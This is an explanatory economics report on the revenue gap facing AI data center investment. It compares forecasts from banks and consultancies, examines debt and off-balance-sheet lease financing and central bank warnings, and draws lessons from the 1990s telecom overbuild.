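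A company can earn a strong average return even when its newest projects earn a poor one. S&P Global (2026) finds that past investment booms reversed when the return on the next investment no longer exceeded the cost of financing it. If a company's older data centers earn 20% and its next one will earn 6%, its accounts still look healthy, but borrowing at 7% to build the next one loses money. None of the optimistic estimates includes the return on the data centers planned for 2030.

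Another hopeful argument compares the required revenue with the size of the market. According to *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026), Pat Grady, Cahn's colleague at Sequoia, compares AI with the $10 trillion to $20 trillion services market instead of the $650 billion software market. Cahn's $3 trillion requirement would be 15% to 30% of the services market. That is possible in principle, but competition could still leave suppliers with a small part of what customers save.

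### The calculations compared

Brief IA (2026), a French newsletter, summarizes the Goldman Sachs estimate in the table. Goldman projected $7.6 trillion of capital spending from 2026 to 2031 and warned that big technology companies might capture only half the profit needed to justify it.

| Date and source | Spending counted | Revenue or income counted | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
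| 2024, Sequoia | A year of Nvidia's chips and the costs of running them, about $300 billion | Sales by companies using the computing | Twice the total cost | $600 billion needed, $500 billion short |
| September 2025, Bain | $500 billion a year by 2030 | All AI revenue, with customers' savings as a source | Capex is 25% of revenue | $2 trillion a year needed, $800 billion short |
| November 2025, JPMorgan, from Tom's Hardware | About $5 trillion through 2030 | Yearly AI revenue | 10% return | $650 billion a year needed |
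| November 2025, UBS | $1.3 trillion a year by 2030 | Big technology companies' operating cash flow | Cash covers capex | Companies can afford it |
| June 2026, JPMorgan, from Estrada | $5.5 trillion through 2030 | Hyperscalers' profits and cash flow | Companies stay profitable and can borrow | Profitable for now |
| June 2026, Goldman Sachs, from Brief IA | $7.6 trillion, 2026 to 2031 | Big technology companies' profit | Profit justifies the spending | Perhaps half of what is needed |
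| July 2026, Sequoia, from 中财网 | $1.5 trillion in 2026 | AI industry revenue | About twice the spending | $3 trillion needed |
| September 2026, Ivezic | Today's spending | AI companies' yearly revenue | Revenue justifies the spending | $2.5 trillion a year needed |
| September 2026, Bain | $1.5 trillion in 2031 | All AI revenue in 2031 | Capex is 25% of revenue | $6 trillion needed, at least $4.2 trillion short |
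| October 2026, Gartner | About $7 trillion, 2026 to 2030 | Data center owners' AI revenue | Full recovery and a 12% return by the end of 2030 | $8.5 trillion needed, $4.9 trillion short |

Bain's and Gartner's estimates agree closely when they use the same definitions. If owners receive 30% of what customers pay, customers must spend about $28 trillion over the period for owners to collect $8.5 trillion. Applying Bain's 25% rule to Gartner's $7 trillion of spending also gives $28 trillion. The match is partly coincidence, since Gartner's deadline is stricter than Bain's and its revenue includes consulting. But the two firms used different methods, so their similar results are better evidence for Bain's ratio than articles that repeat it.

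JPMorgan's $650 billion is harder to reconcile with the rest. Its $5 trillion of spending averages about $1 trillion a year, for which Bain's rule would require $4 trillion of revenue, about six times as much. Unless JPMorgan means income after costs, the two firms disagree about how much it costs to run data centers. In October, the investor and writer Paul Kedrosky released a model that makes such differences easier to trace. According to EconoTimes' *Paul Kedrosky Adds Model to Measure AI Infrastructure Revenue Needs* (2026), users choose the capex, the required return and the cash margin, and the model calculates the yearly revenue needed.

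Even with a common definition, analysts would disagree about how much companies will spend. UBS's year-old forecast for 2030 is $1.3 trillion, while Gartner expects nearly $2 trillion. Citi forecasts $3.8 trillion for the same year, according to Software Strategies Blog, and Bain's rule would require about $15 trillion of revenue for that level of spending. Analysts also disagree about how long investors should wait. Gartner counts revenue as missing in 2030 if it arrives in 2032, but a hyperscaler that expects to dominate the market for decades may be content with a late return.

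In a conversation transcribed by The Capitol Forum, the economist Jessica Wachter describes a paper she wrote with her brother Jonathan that starts from the size of AI investment and works out what it implies for economic growth. This is a good way to find out what investors would have to believe to justify the spending, but it can't show that they are right.

Some people think the buildout is worthwhile even if it loses money. *The Cost of Abundance* (Hunchfox, 2026), published anonymously, projects $3.8 trillion of AI capex from 2023 to 2030, most of it probably unprofitable. It argues that companies should build faster anyway, because cheap AI would speed up science, teaching and medicine, and that investors should take the losses. Cahn made a milder version of this argument in 2024, writing that falling computing prices would help startups and that the harm would fall mainly on investors.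 But JPMorgan expects $4.1 trillion of debt to go into the buildout, so lenders would share any losses with the shareholders who chose to take the risk.

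## What happens if the revenue does not arrive

A revenue shortfall could end in several ways milder than "a major collapse", which TechRadar's headline presented as the only alternative to $6 trillion of revenue. In 2026 customers pay the AI industry less than a tenth of what Bain's rule requires. But there is no glut of computing so far, and companies still pay well to rent six-year-old chips.

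| Outcome | What it means | What would turn it into the next one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue gap | AI earns less than the spending requires | Companies keep building until customers won't pay the full cost of the capacity |
| Overbuilding | Data centers stand idle or sell computing below cost | Investors still price shares and loans as if the missing revenue will come |
| Asset bubble | Shares and loans cost far more than the businesses can repay | The people holding them have borrowed heavily and can't absorb a fall in price |
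| Financial crisis | Lenders take such losses that they stop lending even to sound borrowers | |

These don't have to happen in order. A bubble can form without overbuilding, because a company's shares can be too expensive even when its data centers are full. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) comes close to describing such a bubble when it warns that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies.

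Whether a bubble leads to a crisis depends more on who takes the losses than on how large they are. Shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange lost about $5 trillion in value between 2000 and 2002, which led to a mild recession. Subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit, totaled only about $1.3 trillion in 2007. But banks and funds had bought them with borrowed money, much of it due within days or weeks, and the losses led to the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

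### How a gap closes

The quickest way to close the gap is to cut spending, since under Bain's rule each $1 cut from capex lowers the required revenue by $4. But companies would still have to earn back what they paid for equipment already in place.

Owners could also accept lower returns, but this would have a limited effect because most of the money they need replaces equipment. When companies spend $1.5 trillion a year on equipment that lasts five years, they must recover $1.98 trillion a year, of which only about $480 billion is a 10% return. Giving up that return entirely would lower the required revenue from $6 trillion to about $4.5 trillion, still far more than existing uses are likely to bring in.

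In the harshest outcome, owners write down their data centers and sell them cheaply. A buyer who pays 30 cents on the dollar needs only 30% as much income to earn the same return, so the buyer can profit from a data center that ruined its first owner. That advantage lasts only until the chips wear out, when the buyer has to pay full price for new ones. Gartner expects more than $3.5 trillion of spending to be at risk of write-downs by 2030 and, according to Hong, more than $4 trillion through 2032.

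Level spending, lower returns and higher revenue could together close most of the gap without a collapse. If spending levelled off at $800 billion a year, Bain's rule would require $3.2 trillion of revenue. Owners who accepted a 5% return instead of 10% would need about $2.8 trillion. Existing uses at the top of Bain's range, plus a realistic share of the three new markets Bain has sized, would bring in roughly $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion. Existing uses would have to do very well to reach that total, but it wouldn't depend on products that nobody has invented yet.

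### One data center at half the planned revenue

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, all its equipment lasts five years, and customers buy half as much computing as the owner planned. Running costs fall a little because some machines stand idle.

| | Plan | Half the revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly revenue | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Yearly running costs | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
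| Left each year | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Left over five years | $15 billion | $5 billion |

A rich company that paid for the data center with its own cash expected a return of about 15% a year and instead gets back half its money. Its shareholders lose $5 billion, but it misses no payments. It will probably keep the data center open, because $1 billion a year is better than nothing, and think hard before building another.

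Now suppose the owner put in $2 billion and borrowed the other $8 billion at 8%, to be repaid in five equal yearly payments of about $2 billion. If the plan works, the owner keeps $1 billion a year, an annual return of about 41% on the $2 billion, which is why developers like debt. At half the planned revenue, the data center has $1 billion a year to cover payments of $2 billion, and it defaults in the first year.

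The owner loses the whole $2 billion, and the lenders take over the data center. If they run it themselves, they collect $5 billion over five years instead of the $10 billion they were due. If they sell it to a buyer who wants a 15% return, they get about $3.4 billion and lose the other $4.6 billion they lent.

The data center earns the same amount in both cases, but borrowing turns one company's disappointing investment into a default and passes much of the loss to lenders. The losses spread further if the lenders have borrowed too. If a fund borrowed $5 billion from a bank to help make the $8 billion loan, a $3.4 billion sale would not raise enough to repay the bank, which could lose up to $1.6 billion.

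If a hyperscaler had leased the whole data center for five years at the planned price, the lenders would be repaid in full and the hyperscaler would take the loss instead. Much of the buildout now relies on promises like this.

### How companies are paying for the buildout

Until 2026 the hyperscalers mostly paid for their capital spending with cash from their businesses. 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November Financial Stability Report, says this cash limited their need to borrow "at least until this year". That spending is now overtaking the cash.

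Bonds are filling part of the difference. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Using a broader count, the Fed found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). That debt made up about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by companies outside finance. The Bank of England's share is lower because it counts only hyperscalers' bonds and seems to compare them with a much larger market that includes banks' own bonds.

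In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that an AI bust was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis because companies weren't financing the boom with debt. That argument is much weaker a year later.

Leases matter even more than bonds. A developer builds a data center, a hyperscaler signs a contract to use it, and the developer borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until it starts using the building. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a variation on this at Meta's $27 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana. Meta kept the full debt off its balance sheet by setting up a joint venture that was 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The bonds had a strong A+ rating but paid 6.58%, which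 is high for that rating, so investors evidently saw more risk than the rating agency did.

Several institutions have added up such promises. *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) uses company filings. *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (All-Weather Media, 2026) gives Moody's total, which was only $350 billion in 2023. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) explains what the Bank of England included in its total.

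| Source | Companies | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leung, July | Five hyperscalers | $1.65 trillion, then $2.14 trillion after a new Alphabet filing | Leases not yet started and purchase commitments |
| All-Weather Media, from Moody's, September | The same five | $2.8 trillion | Leases, purchase commitments and guarantees |
| Lichtenberg, from the Fed, November | The five plus Nvidia and Broadcom | More than $3 trillion | Leases not yet started, purchase contracts and guarantees |
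| Lichtenberg, from the ECB, November | Those seven plus Anthropic | More than $4 trillion | Commitments off the balance sheet |
| Faisal, from the Bank of England, November | The five plus SpaceX | Just over $4 trillion | Commitments and existing debt |

Anthropic probably accounts for most of the difference between the Fed's total and the ECB's, since its commitments come to about $900 billion. Including those commitments also counts some data centers twice. If Anthropic promises to rent computing from Google, and Google has promised to lease the building from a developer, the total includes both promises.

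None of these totals is a debt due immediately. Leung found that the five hyperscalers owed about $430 billion in actual borrowings, and that their other commitments run for one to 30 years. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's figure from company filings and found that most of it is the seven companies' own leases and orders. The companies will get computing for that money, though it may be worth less than they agreed to pay.

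Guarantees of other companies' obligations make up only about 4% of the Fed's total, or around $120 billion, and one Nvidia guarantee could account for up to $105 billion of that. Nvidia would have to pay if a tenant at a data center campus in Ohio became insolvent or stopped paying. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years.

Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks, finances many of the riskier projects. According to the Fed, the riskiest slices of data center debt belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) and other private lenders. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, but that includes loans to big technology companies and electric utilities, most of which could repay them even after an AI bust.

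Neoclouds depend on lenders more than hyperscalers do. They and the AI developers also get financial support from their suppliers. 第一财经 reports that chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that back a loan. Nvidia also owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the neocloud CoreWeave. The ECB says such deals "inflate the expected revenues" of both sides, because a supplier's financing creates some of the demand for its own products.

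These arrangements work well while demand is strong. If demand fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its stakes in customers would lose value, and lenders would call on its guarantees, all at about the same time.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says AI financing could run into trouble in a market shock, or if investors came to expect less revenue from AI, according to Morningstar. Shares and bonds could lose value even while sales were growing quickly if, for example, investors decided that AI revenue in 2031 would be $3 trillion instead of $6 trillion.

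The Bank is mainly concerned that trouble could spread. AI companies now raise money from bond investors, private lenders and shareholders at once, and the Bank expects them to need more money in 2027. A fund that loses money on a neocloud's debt may have to sell other assets, such as an ordinary manufacturer's bonds, which would raise that manufacturer's borrowing costs.

AI borrowing may already affect people with no connection to it. The Bank finds that hyperscalers, chipmakers and data center operators together are borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including Britain's. It thinks this may be pushing up interest rates around the world.

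The Bank also calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Faisal. Companies often borrow through special purpose vehicles, which are separate legal entities that each own a single project, and hyperscalers promise various forms of support. A lender to one project may not know how many similar promises the same hyperscaler has made elsewhere.

In the week before the report came out, companies in the Nasdaq index, led by Nvidia, lost more than $4 trillion of value before prices partly recovered. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing, but the Bank found that little of the trouble spread to other markets. It warned that after a more severe shock, investors might also sell government bonds to cover their losses.

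The episode is mildly reassuring, but it tested share prices, not loans. It came just after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. AI companies were still paying their debts then, and a wave of missed payments would test different investors.

A year earlier, the Bank cited forecasts that AI infrastructure spending could pass $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the industry, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. That outside half would average around $500 billion a year. The Fed's figure of $680 billion for the first ten months of 2026 is already well above that.

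The Bank seems much less worried about British banks. Alongside its November warning, it announced lower capital requirements, which could let banks lend another £175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026). In its 2025 stress tests, the banks withstood a simulated recession in which unemployment doubled and the economy shrank by 5%. The ECB takes a similar view of euro area banks but sees more weakness among other financial firms, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

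### The telecom boom of the 1990s

The closest precedent is the rush to lay fiber-optic cable for the internet. In the five years after Congress deregulated the industry in 1996, American telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed. Their yearly spending peaked at about 1.2% of GDP in 2000.

The Fed says investment in data centers may soon outpace that boom. By a cruder measure, it already has. The five hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 equals about 2.4% of American GDP, though that figure includes sites abroad and spending unrelated to AI.

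Telecom executives expected demand to grow far faster than it did. A popular claim at the time was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which would multiply it by more than 12 in a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was doubling about once a year. Even with such fast growth, the industry went bust. AI sales could likewise double in 2027 and still disappoint the people who paid for the data centers.

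Many of the builders failed. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. An investor from Singapore later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom followed in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, after hiding its losses through accounting fraud. That month the head of the US telecom regulator told the Senate that the industry had lost about half a million jobs and $2 trillion of market value.

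The cable remained useful. By one widely quoted estimate, companies were using less than 3% of the installed fiber in 2001, and most of it was still unused four years later. Google and others bought unused fiber cheaply, and it later carried online video and cloud computing, but the profits did not go to the investors who had first paid for the network.

AI chips probably won't get the second life that fiber-optic cable did. A cable left unused for three years loses perhaps an eighth of its useful life, while a chip that lasts five years loses more than half. Better lasers and switches also made old fiber more valuable by letting each strand carry more traffic, whereas better chips make old ones less valuable because both compete for the same electricity.

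Buildings and power connections are the AI assets most like dark fiber because they could outlast a slump. They make up about 40% of the cost under Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions, so they would account for roughly $2.8 trillion of the $7 trillion that Gartner expects companies to spend by 2030. Companies would have to earn back the other $4.2 trillion quickly or not at all.

In other respects, the AI buildout is safer than the telecom buildout was. Buyers commit to most chips in advance, and the largest builders are some of the most profitable companies in the world. Unlike Global Crossing, they have other businesses, such as search and online retail, to support them while they wait for demand.

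### What a cut in spending would do to US growth

The Bank of England estimated that AI investment was behind half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, and that AI drove two thirds of the S&P 500's gains that year, according to The Edge Singapore. The economy was growing at an annual rate of only about 1.6% at the time, so half of its growth was about 0.8 percentage points.

Growth depends on how much spending changes from one year to the next. If companies spend $600 billion on data centers two years in a row, the spending adds nothing to growth in the second year. Money spent on chips imported from Taiwan adds to Taiwan's output, not America's.

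The table is based on the assumptions that companies spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States in one year, that half of any change in spending goes to imports, and that the economy produces $32 trillion a year.

| AI spending the next year | Change | Direct effect on US growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $850 billion | + $250 billion | + 0.4 points |
| $600 billion | None | None |
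| $400 billion | − $200 billion | − 0.3 points |
| $200 billion | − $400 billion | − 0.6 points |

A one-third cut in AI spending after a boom year would lower economic growth by about 0.7 percentage points. An economy growing at 2% would slow noticeably but wouldn't shrink. Construction workers and equipment makers would lose business, and some electric utilities would be left with power plants they had built for data centers. Other customers could face higher bills unless the utilities' contracts made the data centers pay for those plants.

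A fall in share prices could do more damage. Economists often estimate that households spend 2 to 4 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. If Americans lost $15 trillion on their shares, they would cut their spending by $300 billion to $600 billion, or about 1% to 2% of GDP. Together with a sharp cut in AI investment, that would probably cause a recession.

Some of the damage would reverse itself. Memory chips, electricians and power equipment would become cheaper for everyone else, and less AI borrowing would reduce the upward pressure on interest rates. The Fed could also cut rates, as it did in 2001. But share prices can fall in a week, and this relief would take a year or more to arrive.

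### Whether the losses would be bearable

In *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, Feeley (2026) argues that private lenders have accepted chips as security for their loans even though chips quickly lose most of their value, and that the American government will end up bearing the risk. The title refers to the mortgage company that the government rescued in 2008. The argument is strongest for loans that last longer than the chips that secure them. Two years into a five-year loan, a lender may find that the borrower can't pay and the chips are worth less than the amount still owed.

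Fed governor Michael Barr is more concerned about how opaque the financing is. He said in November that its complexity can make a selloff worse once investors turn nervous, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". People who can't tell which funds hold bad loans may also pull their money out of good ones. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 market contacts, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring.

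The ECB expects hyperscalers' hidden obligations to turn gradually into recorded debt if AI earnings disappoint. This would be a slower version of what happened in December 2007, when the bank Citigroup took $49 billion of assets back onto its balance sheet from vehicles it had set up to keep them off it. An important difference from 2008 is that Citigroup's vehicles relied on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew, so they ran out of money within months. Most data center bonds run for many years, and their holders can sell them at a loss but can't demand early repayment.

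The hyperscalers could probably absorb their share of the losses. If they own almost half of the $3.5 trillion that Gartner considers at risk, and had to write off their entire share between 2027 and 2030, they would lose around $430 billion a year. That is slightly more than the five companies' combined profit in 2025. Their shareholders would have a terrible few years, but a write-down uses no cash, and the companies' older businesses would still bring in plenty. Oracle is the most vulnerable of the five. In December 2025 the Bank of England pointed to the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default as a warning sign, noting that the company has less spare cash than some of its larger rivals.

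The most likely result of a large shortfall is heavy losses for shareholders, failures among neoclouds and developers, and trouble at some private lenders. A wider crisis would also require those lenders to owe a lot of short-term debt to banks or nervous investors. The Fed says private deals make the total debt hard to measure, so the risk of a wider crisis is uncertain.

In the example of the $10 billion data center, the owner gains the equivalent of about $1.4 billion today if the project succeeds, after allowing for a 10% return, and loses about $6.2 billion if it sells half as much computing as planned. On those numbers alone, the company should build only if it is more than 80% sure of the demand, but building too little also has costs.

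The decision changes if customers who can't get computing leave for a rival and don't come back. A hyperscaler that believes losing them would cost it another $5 billion can sensibly build a data center that has about an even chance of losing money. Too little capacity also means higher prices and longer waits for people who use AI. But a lender who finances the data center gets only interest if it succeeds and may lose half the loan if it fails.
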